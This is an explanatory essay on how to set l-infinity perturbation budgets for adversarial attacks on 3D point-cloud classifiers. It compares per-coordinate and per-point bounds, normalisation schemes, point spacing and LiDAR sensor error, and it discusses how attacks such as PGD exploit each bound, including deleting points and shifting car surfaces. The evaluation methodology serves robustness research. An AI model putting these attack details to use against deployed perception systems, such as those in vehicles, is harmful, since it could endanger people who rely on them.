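# Choosing an l-infinity perturbation budget for point clouds so that the changes stay imperceptible

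## Point clouds, adversarial perturbations and the budget used for images

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Most early research dealt with images, where the attacker slightly adjusts pixel values. Later researchers applied the idea to point clouds, the form in which laser scanners and depth cameras record three-dimensional shapes, where the attacker slightly moves points. In both cases, the attacker usually limits the change with a budget, ε (epsilon), which is the most that any single input value may change. This limit is called an l-infinity bound, and attackers hope that a low enough ε will keep the change invisible to people. The customary value for small colour photographs is 8/255, but it cannot be applied directly to point clouds because they have no pixel values.

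### Point clouds and ModelNet40

A point cloud is a set of $n$ points, each with x, y and z coordinates. A computer stores it as a table with $n$ rows and three columns, but changing the order of the rows doesn't change the object. In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) therefore required a network that takes in $n$ points to give the same output for all $n!$ orderings.

Some point clouds come from sensors. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) mentions LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and stereo reconstruction, which works out depth from overlapping photographs. A scan has points only where the sensor had a view of the surface, so the far side of an object is usually missing and distant parts are sparse. Other clouds come from computer-aided design (CAD) models, whose surfaces are meshes of flat faces. A program picks faces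 at random, with probability proportional to their area, and places a point somewhere on each, which spreads the points over the whole surface at roughly even density.

ModelNet40, the standard test collection for object classification, contains 12,311 CAD models of man-made objects in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from each model and rescaled the cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1, and Wang and colleagues did the same. After this normalisation, every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and an airplane and a cup are about the same size. During training, Qi and colleagues also jittered every point with random noise whose standard deviation was 0.02 in these units. Their network was therefore trained on displacements of about that size, but only random ones.

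PointNet, by Qi and colleagues, runs the same small neural network on every point separately, turning its three coordinates into a long list of features. For each feature it keeps only the largest value found at any point (max pooling), and further layers turn those maxima into a score for each category. Because a maximum does not depend on order, the order of the points does not affect the output. The output is determined by a limited set of "critical points", at most one per feature, and removing half of the points at random lowered accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points. DGCNN, by Wang and colleagues, links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, computes features from the point's position and the offsets to those neighbours, and takes the maximum over them. The next layer repeats this with new neighbours, chosen by similarity of features. Moving one point in DGCNN therefore changes the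 features of the points around it too, whereas in PointNet it changes only that point's features. On ModelNet40, PointNet reached 89.2% accuracy and DGCNN reached 92.9%.

### How an attack works and how researchers score it

A network that tolerates random jitter can still fail badly when someone chooses the displacements. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why. If a classifier computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and each input may move by up to ε, the most damaging change moves every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, this shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with $n$ even though no input moves by more than ε. With random noise, the effects on the sum mostly cancel.

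Inputs in the two standard benchmarks have the same number of values. A 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 3,072 values, and so does a cloud of 1,024 points. The number of values that can be changed therefore does not explain why the budget is harder to choose for point clouds.

For a neural network, the gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of size ε along its sign and called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test:

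$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. Each step moves every value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two pixel levels each with a budget of eight levels, so a value that kept moving one way would reach the limit at the fourth step and stay there. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes an earlier "basic iterative method" as essentially the same procedure, except that the library's PGD adds an optional random starting point.

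Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly equal. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack does much better. If that is right, a network's accuracy at a given ε depends mainly on the network and ε, and only a little on the attacker's skill, which makes the choice of ε even more important.

Two common scores are adversarial accuracy, the share of objects that the classifier still gets right under attack, and attack success rate, the share of attacked objects that it gets wrong. They need not add up to 100%, because some researchers attack only the objects that the classifier got right before the attack, as Liu, Yu and Su (2019) did in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. PointNet classified about 90% of ModelNet40 correctly, and their strongest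 attack succeeded on 90.1% of those objects, which puts adversarial accuracy at about 9%. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, define success more strictly, counting an attack only if the classifier gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker picked in advance.

Adversarial training is the main defence. At each step of training, the attack perturbs the examples and the network learns from the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

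$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The budget sits inside the definition of what the network should learn. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Their network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, held up well at the ε used in training and dropped sharply soon after it. Point clouds have proved harder. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, report that PGD with a budget of 0.05 left an ordinary PointNet correct on 1.3% of objects. A PointNet with adversarial training at that budget kept 16.1%, and 80.5% on clean objects. Nobody can say whether 16.1% is alarming without knowing what a displacement of 0.05 looks like.

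### What 8/255 means for an image

An ordinary digital photograph stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 then means that no colour channel of any pixel changes by more than 8 on the original scale, about 3% of the range. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out in defining the norm, so all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once.

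Several properties of images make this workable. Every image uses the same scale from 0 to 255, whatever it shows, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how attacks clip their results to that range. The smallest possible change is one level, so a budget is a number of levels. The pixel grid is also fixed, so a perturbation can make a pixel lighter or darker but cannot move it closer to its neighbours or leave a gap.

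Texture also helps, though less dependably. In fur or foliage, neighbouring pixels often differ by more than eight levels already, and those differences hide added noise, an effect vision scientists call masking. A clear sky provides much less masking. The same eight-level change can therefore be invisible in one part of a photograph and faintly visible in another, which the bound doesn't account for.

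### Where the number came from

The original argument for an l-infinity bound was based more on how images are stored than on what people can see. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every change to the input is too small for the camera or file to record. Their best-known demonstration used ε = 0.007, which matched the smallest bit of the image encoding after pixels were converted to the network's numerical scale.

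The argument covers only changes of less than one level. A change of eight levels is stored in the file, where any program can read it, so anyone who defends 8/255 has to appeal to what people can see. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used changes larger than one level, with ε = 0.1 on a rescaled CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on MNIST. For MNIST they explained that a pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. Legibility is a reasonable standard, but it is different from imperceptibility, because a legible digit can still look dirty.

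Mądry and colleagues meant their allowed set to capture perceptual similarity. They took the l-infinity ball as a natural choice and called for more comprehensive notions of similarity in future work. They set ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, but the main text doesn't explain the choice of 8. They may not have been the first to use it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that Kurakin and colleagues had already tried budgets from 2 to 32, a range that includes 8, on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They found FGSM error rates of 63 to 69% across that range.

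Later work treats 8/255 as one budget among several. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports CIFAR-10 results at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, in steps of 2/255. With the paper's own training method, N-FGSM, accuracy under attack is 81.4% at 2/255, 49.5% at 8/255 and 25.0% at 16/255, so the field's headline accuracy depends heavily on which budget is the convention.

Goodfellow (2018) later wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically, and that some are better than others at keeping the label intact. In his example from MNIST, a 7 and a 9 were only 3.21 apart in straight-line distance over the whole image, but at least one pixel differed by 0.996 of the full range. A tight l-infinity bound would therefore prevent an attacker from turning that 7 into that 9, while a bound on straight-line distance might allow it. This is a good reason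 to prefer one norm over another, at least for images that are nearly black and white, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice the noise.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) studied this question with human participants in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. They first pointed out that two images can look alike without being close in any of the usual norms. In their two examples from earlier work, a slight rotation or shift produced an l-infinity distance of at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Defences that rely on the norm can therefore miss such changes. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that models hardened against l-infinity noise still fail on small rotations and translations.

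Sharif and colleagues then tested the converse, whether images that are close in a norm always look alike. They recruited 399 participants for three online studies, one for each common norm. Each participant labelled 25 images. Some saw originals, others saw the output of a standard attack, and others saw images that the researchers had altered, within the same distance limit, to mislead people as well as networks. When the researchers altered about 4% of the pixels in a digit, participants named the right digit only 3% of the time.

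That figure is for the norm that counts altered pixels without limiting how much each one changes, so it is not evidence against 8/255 in particular. The method also misses some visible changes, because a participant who notices speckle all over a picture and still answers "frog" is counted as having seen no change. These studies can therefore expose a visible difference but cannot establish invisibility. Sharif and colleagues note that published adversarial images may well have been imperceptible, but the norms and thresholds do not ensure it. They conclude that closeness in these norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for images to look alike. Even so, 8/255 remains a convention that works tolerably well on photographs, for reasons that depend a lot on the properties of photographs.

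Most of those reasons do not apply to point clouds. Normalisation gives coordinates a common range, but they have no 256 levels, and moving a point changes the object's shape, whereas changing a pixel changes only a colour. Xiang and colleagues objected early on that the usual norms suit irregular point clouds poorly, although they used one when the attack only shifted existing points. Liu and colleagues found that perturbations are easier to see in 3D because stray points stand out from the object. Applying the image fraction of 8/255 to a range from −1 to 1 gives a budget of about 0.063. Sun and colleagues used 0.05 and say only that they set it "empirically".

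## What an l-infinity bound allows when the inputs are coordinates

A budget of 0.05 for a point cloud can mean that no coordinate changes by more than 0.05, or that no point moves farther than 0.05 in a straight line. Researchers use both meanings, often without saying which. A point can move up to 73% farther under the first than under the second.

### The two definitions

Call the original cloud's table of coordinates $X$. The attacker adds a second table of the same size, $\Delta$:

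$$X' = X + \Delta$$

Row $i$ of $\Delta$, written $\delta_i$, holds the changes to the three coordinates of point $i$.

Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, present an attack meant to carry over to networks that the attacker cannot inspect. They limit the largest entry anywhere in $\Delta$:

$$\max_i \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute change among the point's three coordinates. Limiting it to ε gives the l-infinity bound in the strict sense, or per-coordinate bound, which keeps each point inside an axis-aligned cube of side 2ε centred on its original position. PGD's projection step clips each entry of $\Delta$ to [−ε, ε], just as it does for pixel values.

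Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Topo-ADV*, whose attack alters features of a shape such as loops and cavities, limit the straight-line distance instead:

$$\|\delta_i\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_{i,x}^2 + \delta_{i,y}^2 + \delta_{i,z}^2} \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

The per-point bound keeps each point inside a ball of radius ε around its original position. To project onto this ball, the program shortens any displacement longer than ε to length ε without changing its direction.

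Suppose ε is 0.05 and a gradient step has moved a point by (0.09, 0.02, 0.01). Clipping each coordinate to ε gives (0.05, 0.02, 0.01), which has length 0.055 and points in a different direction. Shortening the whole vector to length ε gives about (0.049, 0.011, 0.005), which keeps the original direction.

The change of direction matters when an attack is designed to move points in particular directions. Nampoothiry and colleagues first remove the part of each displacement that is perpendicular to the surface, so that points slide along it, and only then limit the length. Clipping at that stage could push points off any surface tilted relative to the axes.

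Both bounds are hard limits. Xiang and colleagues instead added the size of the perturbation to the loss as a penalty, which discourages large displacements without forbidding them. The size therefore results from the attack instead of being set as a budget. When Hamdi and colleagues compared their attack with two older ones that used such penalties, they added the clipping step to both so that every attack had the same limit.

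### One word for several limits

Hamdi and colleagues call their limit a "norm-budget", and Nampoothiry and colleagues call theirs a "bounded budget". Other researchers use the word more broadly. The defence paper *3D-ANC* (2025) lists several norms under "perturbation budget", including L0, which counts changes. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019), Zhang, Yang and colleagues use "attack budget" to mean an average distance when the attack shifts points and a number of points when it removes them.

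A paper's wording can suggest a per-point bound when its method uses a per-coordinate one. Hamdi and colleagues' main text describes the l-infinity distance as the "maximum point perturbation", but their formula and clipping step are per-coordinate. Sun and colleagues call their 0.05 the "maximum per-point perturbation", but their attack takes sign steps and projects onto the l-infinity ball, which is a cube in each point's three coordinates. Points could therefore move farther than 0.05 in the attack under which the adversarially trained PointNet kept 16.1% accuracy.

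Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use both bounds in *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*. They state an l-infinity constraint and justify it as the most widely used in the field. But their algorithm keeps only the part of each displacement along the surface normal and, if its Euclidean length exceeds ε, scales it down to ε. If the algorithm does this to each point separately, which is the natural reading, it enforces a per-point Euclidean bound. The results still satisfy the l-infinity constraint, because a ball of radius ε fits inside the cube that the constraint defines, but the attack never uses the part of the cube outside the ball.

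When a paper's text doesn't make clear which bound it uses, the projection step in its code usually does. Clipping coordinates enforces the per-coordinate bound, and dividing each point's displacement by its length enforces the per-point bound.

### How the cube and the ball compare

Take any displacement and let $m$ be its largest coordinate change, ignoring signs. The sum of the three squared changes is at least $m^2$, because $m^2$ is one of the terms, and at most $3m^2$, because no term is larger. Taking square roots gives

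$$\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \sqrt{3}\,\|\delta_i\|_\infty$$

The ball of radius ε therefore lies inside the cube and touches the middle of each face. The cube lies inside a ball of radius $\sqrt{3}\,\epsilon$, which touches its corners. With ε at 0.05, a point that moves to a corner travels about 0.087.

The cube has volume $8\epsilon^3$ and the ball $\tfrac{4}{3}\pi\epsilon^3$, so the cube is $6/\pi \approx 1.91$ times as large. The per-point bound therefore excludes about 48% of the cube. If an attack starts by placing each of 1,024 points uniformly at random in its cube, as many versions of PGD do, about 488 of them will violate the per-point bound before the first gradient step.

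A network that withstands every perturbation within the per-coordinate bound at 0.05 therefore also withstands every perturbation within the per-point bound of the same size. But robustness under the per-point bound at 0.05 guarantees robustness under the per-coordinate bound only up to $0.05/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.029.

The usual attacks push points towards the corners. A sign step changes x, y and z by equal amounts, so a point whose gradient has no zero entries can move in only eight directions, each towards a corner. Liu and colleagues objected that the sign operation "severely limits the number of perturbation directions in 3D space", and they preferred steps that follow the gradient's actual direction. Sun and colleagues' test attack takes 200 steps of ε/10, and ten sign steps in a constant direction are enough to move a point from its original position to a corner. A per-coordinate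 budget of 0.05 is therefore better treated as allowing a point to move a distance of 0.087.

### The cube depends on the axes

The sides of the cube are parallel to the axes, so a point may move farther diagonally than along an axis. It may move up to 0.05 along x, 0.071 along the diagonal between x and y, and 0.087 along the diagonal between all three axes.

Under the per-coordinate bound, how far an attacker can move points off a surface depends on the object's orientation. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker can raise points at most 0.05 above a flat tabletop that is perpendicular to the z axis. If the table is tilted until the perpendicular to its top points at a corner of the cube of allowed displacements, the attacker can raise the same points by 0.087. Rotating the original and perturbed clouds together can also make an allowed perturbation forbidden. The per-point bound avoids both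 problems because rotation preserves lengths.

Images don't have this problem because their axes mean something, and nobody rotates a photograph's colours into new axes before classifying it. For a point cloud, whoever prepared the file often chose the directions of x, y and z arbitrarily.

The dependence also affects adversarial training. Sun and colleagues note that the standard PointNet code rotates training objects at random. If the attack comes after the rotation, the cubes stay aligned with the axes while the object turns, so the network trains against a different set of perturbations of the same object each time. They later removed the rotation to simplify the task, since they were not studying robustness to rotation.

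### Every point at once, or a few points a long way

Neither bound limits how many points move, because each point has its own allowance regardless of how far the others move. With a budget on the l2 norm of the whole cloud, all the points share one allowance, because the norm is the square root of the sum of all $3n$ squared coordinate changes. To enforce this budget, Hamdi and colleagues shrink the whole table $\Delta$ by a single factor whenever its norm exceeds the limit.

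If all $3n$ coordinates change by ε, the l2 norm of the perturbation over the whole cloud is $\epsilon\sqrt{3n}$. If all $n$ points move a distance of ε, it is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For 1,024 points, the limits compare as follows.

| Limit | Farthest that one point can move | Largest whole-cloud l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Per-coordinate bound, ε = 0.05 | 0.087 | 2.77 |
| Per-point bound, ε = 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
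| Whole-cloud l2 budget of 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The last row shows the danger of setting only a whole-cloud budget. An attacker could use all of it to move one point 1.6 units away from an object whose radius is 1.

One attack that Liu and colleagues tested comes close to this. At each of ten steps, it picks the most influential point and shifts all three of its coordinates by 0.5, which moves the point a distance of 0.87. The perturbation's l2 norm over the whole cloud averaged 2.6, slightly less than the 2.77 that a per-coordinate bound of 0.05 allows. Two perturbations can therefore have nearly the same l2 norm even though one moves all 1,024 points by less than a tenth of the object's radius and the other moves at most ten points by most of the radius.

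Attackers don't usually go to that extreme, but a whole-cloud budget pushes them towards it. For small displacements, the rise in the loss is roughly the sum, over all points, of the size of each point's gradient times the distance the point moves along it. Under a per-point bound, the attacker does best by moving every point the full distance, however small its gradient, because moving one point doesn't limit how far the others can move. Under a whole-cloud budget, the attacker does best by moving each point in proportion to its gradient, so a point with ten times the gradient moves ten times as far. Liu and colleagues found that a whole-cloud budget can create outliers for this reason, and they say that a per-point bound does not.

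An l-infinity bound permits every point to move, but an attack may leave some in place. In PointNet, a point that supplies none of the maxima has no gradient, so a gradient step does not move it. Liu and colleagues' single-step per-point attack, with ε at 0.05, should give a whole-cloud norm of 1.6 if all 1,024 points move. They report an average of 1.2, which is about what would result if 580 points moved the full distance and the rest stayed still. Still, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Less Is More* that most attacks on point clouds perturb a large number of points. They propose a sparse attack that moves only a small, jointly chosen subset, though moving fewer points does not allow larger moves under an l-infinity bound.

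Whether an l-infinity or an l2 budget is more dangerous depends on the classifier. Sun and colleagues compared them on GvG-PointNet++, a defended network that predicts the object's centre from each local patch of the cloud and ignores any patch whose prediction is too far off. An attacker can exploit this by spoiling so many predictions that too few patches remain for a correct answer. When Sun and colleagues attacked the predictions directly, adversarial accuracy fell to 0.0% under an l-infinity budget of 0.05 and to 8.5% under the smallest l2 budget they tried. They explain that the l-infinity attack gives every point the same allowance and so disturbs many patches, whereas the l2 attack concentrates on key points with large gradients.

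The l-infinity budget was much tighter than the l2 budget. Sun and colleagues set the l2 limit at $\delta\sqrt{3n}$, so $\delta$ caps the root-mean-square change per coordinate, and their smallest value was 0.08. For 1,024 points that is a norm of 4.43. Every perturbation within the l-infinity budget of 0.05 has a norm of at most 2.77, so the l2 attack could have used any of them but failed to find them. The l2 attack also ran for 50 steps and the l-infinity attack for 200, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the norm. I would put more weight on the explanation than on the size of the gap.

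Liu and colleagues found much less difference on an undefended PointNet, where the repeated attack succeeded on 90.1% of objects with a whole-cloud budget of 1 and on 88.1% with a per-point budget of 0.05. The difference appeared after they adversarially trained a network on single-step whole-cloud perturbations and tested it on 16 easily distinguished categories. The error rate under the repeated whole-cloud attack fell from 74.2% to 37.1%, but under the repeated per-point attack it fell only from 64.5% to 59.1%. A defence trained with one kind of budget may therefore protect little against another, even when undefended networks are about equally vulnerable to both.

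### The bound needs matched points

All of these limits rely on subtracting row $i$ of the original cloud from row $i$ of the perturbed cloud. This makes sense only if both clouds have the same number of rows and row $i$ describes the same point in each. Hamdi and colleagues state this assumption and restrict their attack to shifting points, which preserves the matching.

Many attacks add or delete points instead of moving them. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) divides attacks into those that add points, delete points or change coordinates, and reports that the last group has received the most attention. An added point has no original position from which to measure a displacement, and a deleted point has no new one, so an l-infinity budget limits neither operation. An attacker could delete a chair's legs without using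 any of the budget, as long as the remaining points stay in place.

Xiang and colleagues therefore used different measures when their attack added points. They measured the distance from each added point to the nearest original point, took either the largest (Hausdorff) or the average (Chamfer) of these distances, and also counted the added points that lay away from the surface. They did not let the attacker delete points, so that the cloud would still cover the object. Zhang and colleagues allowed deletion, but their one-way Chamfer distance was then always zero because each remaining point coincides with an original, so they limited the number of deleted points instead.

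Reordering the rows of a point cloud can produce a large l-infinity distance without changing the object. For example, swapping the rows for an airplane's two wingtips leaves the airplane unchanged, but row-by-row subtraction gives two displacements as long as the wingspan. A researcher therefore cannot check an l-infinity budget by subtracting two files without knowing whether their rows match.

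Rotating the whole object keeps the rows matched, but the resulting coordinate changes have little to do with shape. Turning an object of radius 1 by three degrees can move its outermost points by about 0.052, which exceeds a per-point budget of 0.05.

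## Relating epsilon to object size, point spacing and physical length

After normalisation, coordinates have no unit, so a budget of 0.05 is small or large only relative to some other length. The most useful lengths for comparison are the size of the object, the gaps between its points and, for scans of real objects, a distance in metres. The same budget can be small relative to one of these and large relative to another.

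### Object size

If epsilon is 8/255 of the coordinate range, as for images, it equals 0.063 for coordinates from −1 to 1 and 0.031 for coordinates from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues used 0.05, which is 2.5% of the range from −1 to 1 and slightly tighter than 0.063.

Neither conversion has a perceptual basis. A change of eight levels is hard to see in a photograph because people are poor at noticing small differences in brightness, but that doesn't show how well they notice changes in position. A fairer comparison would let the attacker move pixels. A distance of 8/255 of the width of a CIFAR-10 image is about one pixel, and moving every pixel that far in any direction the attacker chose would badly distort the edges in a picture only 32 pixels wide. For a point cloud on a screen, the visible size of a displacement depends on how large the program draws the object. If an object of width 2 fills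 500 pixels, a displacement of 0.063 covers about 16 of them, and zooming in makes it larger. Sun and colleagues noted that no quantitative study had established how much perturbation people tolerate in point clouds, so they had nothing to calibrate a budget against.

The range is also a poor reference for judging epsilon on objects that don't fill it. A guitar 1 m long, 38 cm wide and 10 cm deep has a bounding sphere with a radius of about 54 cm, so an epsilon of 0.063 corresponds to 3.4 cm. That is about 3% of the guitar's length but a third of its depth.

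The meaning of ε also depends on how the clouds are normalised. *PointNet* and *Point Cloud Attacks in Graph Spectral Domain* (2022) scale each cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. *SO-Net* (2018) places each cloud inside a unit cube, which strictly has sides of length 1, though people sometimes use the term for the cube from −1 to 1. *Evaluating Deep Clustering Algorithms on Non-Categorical 3D CAD Models* (2024) scales each axis separately to run from 0 to 1.

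Take a car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. Half the diagonal of its bounding box is 2.54 m, which is its radius if the program centres the box and the car reaches the corners. The same ε of 0.05 then stands for these distances:

| Normalisation | Distance that 0.05 stands for on the car |
|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1 | 12.7 cm |
| Cube from −1 to 1 | 11.3 cm |
| Cube with sides of length 1 | 22.5 cm |
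| Each axis separately from 0 to 1 | 22.5 cm lengthwise, 9 cm across, 7.5 cm vertically |

No fixed factor converts a budget for objects scaled to fit a sphere of radius 1 into one for objects scaled to fit a cube of side 1. Switching from the sphere to the cube doubles the physical distance that ε represents on a ball or a long rod, but increases it by only 15% on a box with equal sides. Scaling the axes separately causes more trouble, because a per-point ball in the normalised coordinates becomes an ellipsoid on the real object. It also fails on flat objects, which have almost no thickness to stretch, and *Evaluating Deep Clustering Algorithms on Non-Categorical 3D CAD Models* mentions objects that are "too thin to normalize".

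Random scaling during training has a similar effect. *SO-Net* multiplies each training cloud by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. Adding adversarial training after that step with ε = 0.05 would make the budget vary between 0.042 and 0.063 in the original units.

An l-infinity bound can also be too loose to keep changes small. *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019) describes an attack that keeps every coordinate change below 1 on clouds that fit in a unit sphere. A point could move almost half the object's width within that limit, so the attack relies on distance penalties to keep the changes small.

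### Point spacing

Suppose $N$ points lie evenly on a surface of area $A$. Each point has an area of $A/N$ to itself, and if that area is roughly square, the spacing is $\sqrt{A/N}$. A sphere of radius 1 has area $4\pi$, so the spacing is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{4\pi}{N}}$$

This gives 0.111 for 1,024 points and 0.035 for 10,000, the number per model in the prepared ModelNet data that *SO-Net* uses.

Programs usually sample points at random, which leaves clumps and gaps. The chance that a point has no neighbour within distance $r$ is then about $e^{-\pi r^2 N/A}$, and integrating this over all $r$ gives the mean distance to the nearest neighbour:

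$$\bar d = \int_0^\infty e^{-\pi r^2 N/A}\,dr = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{N}}$$

The mean neighbour distance is half the even spacing, or about 0.055 for 1,024 points on the sphere and 0.018 for 10,000. A budget of 0.05 is slightly less than the mean for 1,024 points and 2.8 times the mean for 10,000. Even with 1,024 points, about 47% have a neighbour within 0.05, so an attacker could move nearly half of them exactly to another point's original position.

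Most objects have less surface area than the sphere that encloses them, so their points lie closer together. Treated as a closed box, the car above has a surface area of 35 m², or 5.5 in normalised units. With 1,024 random points, the mean nearest-neighbour distance is about 0.036, or 9 cm, and a budget of 0.05 exceeds it by more than a third. A CAD model with seats and a dashboard would have more surface area, so its points would be farther apart. These are geometric estimates, which can be replaced with measured values by averaging the nearest-neighbour distances in each cloud.

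In a LiDAR scan, point spacing depends mainly on distance from the sensor. *A Novel Calibration Board and Experiments for 3D LiDAR and Camera Calibration* gives a horizontal resolution of 0.4 degrees for the Velodyne VLP-32C. On a surface facing the sensor, neighbouring points are therefore about 7 cm apart at 10 m and 35 cm apart at 50 m. A 5 cm displacement is about 70% of the spacing at 10 m and 14% at 50 m.

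### Limiting each displacement to the neighbour distance

Liu and colleagues used point spacing to set a limit in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*. For each clean cloud, they computed the mean distance from a point to its nearest neighbour, $\bar d$, and clipped the length of every displacement to match it. As a cap, the rule is

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i \cdot \min\left(1,\ \frac{\bar d}{\|\delta_i\|_2}\right)$$

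Their printed formula lacks the minimum, so taken literally it would also lengthen every displacement shorter than $\bar d$. Their results fit a cap better, because the average norm of the perturbation over the whole cloud was 0.6 without the rule and 0.4 with it. If 580 points, the number inferred earlier for their single-step attack, had each moved a typical neighbour distance of 0.04, the norm would have been about 0.96.

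Under the rule, the attack still succeeded most of the time. On ModelNet40, its success rate fell from 90.1% to 77.0% against PointNet and from 96.4% to 91.2% against PointNet++, a later version that processes points in local groups. Liu and colleagues rank the clipped attack as the second least perceptible of those they tried. They support this ranking with pictures and norms but report no test with viewers.

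Unlike a fixed ε, the rule adapts to point density, so quadrupling the number of points halves the limit. The rule doesn't need a mesh, and because the limit scales with the object, it doesn't require choosing a normalisation. It also prevents the extreme outliers that a whole-cloud budget permits.

But the limit depends on how the points were sampled. For the same object and number of points, a sampler that spreads the points evenly can nearly double the mean neighbour distance compared with random sampling, and so nearly double the budget. Duplicate points lower the mean, and stray points raise it.

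A single average spacing also can't describe a cloud whose density varies. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that objects near the vehicle have denser points than distant ones. A limit based on the average spacing across a whole street scene would be too loose for the nearest car and needlessly tight for the farthest. Computing the spacing separately around each point would help if the object has enough points. The Waymo driving dataset includes objects with five or fewer, which is too few for a typical spacing to mean much.

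A more basic objection is that the neighbour distance measures how coarsely the cloud samples the surface. A point can move that far straight out of a flat panel while all its neighbours stay put. In their later paper, Liu, Yu and Su instead measured distance from the object's surface, which they describe as less sensitive to point density. The neighbour rule seems most useful as a second cap, alongside a limit tied to the object's shape.

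### Physical length and sensor error

When an object's real size is known, multiplying ε by the radius that normalisation scaled to 1 gives a physical distance. On the car, a budget of 0.05 is 13 cm and 0.16 would be 41 cm. Under the per-coordinate bound at 0.05, a point that moves to the corner of its cube travels 22 cm. On an object with a radius of 25 cm, such as a small stool, 0.05 is only 1.25 cm.

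Some researchers justify small displacements by noting that sensor measurements also contain errors. Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) describe the perturbations in *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness* as imperceptible and within the margins of sensor noise. Readers can roughly check this claim against documented sensor errors.

Most of the error figures for LiDAR are a few centimetres. *On-Site Sensor Recalibration of a Spinning Multi-Beam LiDAR System* reports an average root-mean-square error of about 2.5 cm for a Velodyne HDL-64E S2. *A Novel Calibration Board and Experiments for 3D LiDAR and Camera Calibration* gives the VLP-32C an accuracy of ±5 cm below 50 m and ±10 cm from 50 to 200 m. *Performance Verification of Autonomous Driving LiDAR Sensors under Rainfall Conditions in Darkroom* gives ±3 cm for the VLP-32. The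 Velodyne Puck manual lists a typical error of 3 cm at any distance, but *Camera-Aided Orientation of Mobile Lidar Point Clouds* cites evidence that accuracy falls with distance and depends on the material. On the car, errors of 2.5 and 5 cm correspond to 0.010 and 0.020 in normalised units.

A budget of 0.05 on a car is well outside ordinary LiDAR error at short range. In *Performance Evaluation of MEMS-Based Automotive LiDAR Sensor and Its Simulation Model*, a real sensor measured a 1.76 m wide vehicle as 1.74 m wide from 12 m away. An attacker with this budget could widen the example car by 25 cm by pushing both sides outwards.

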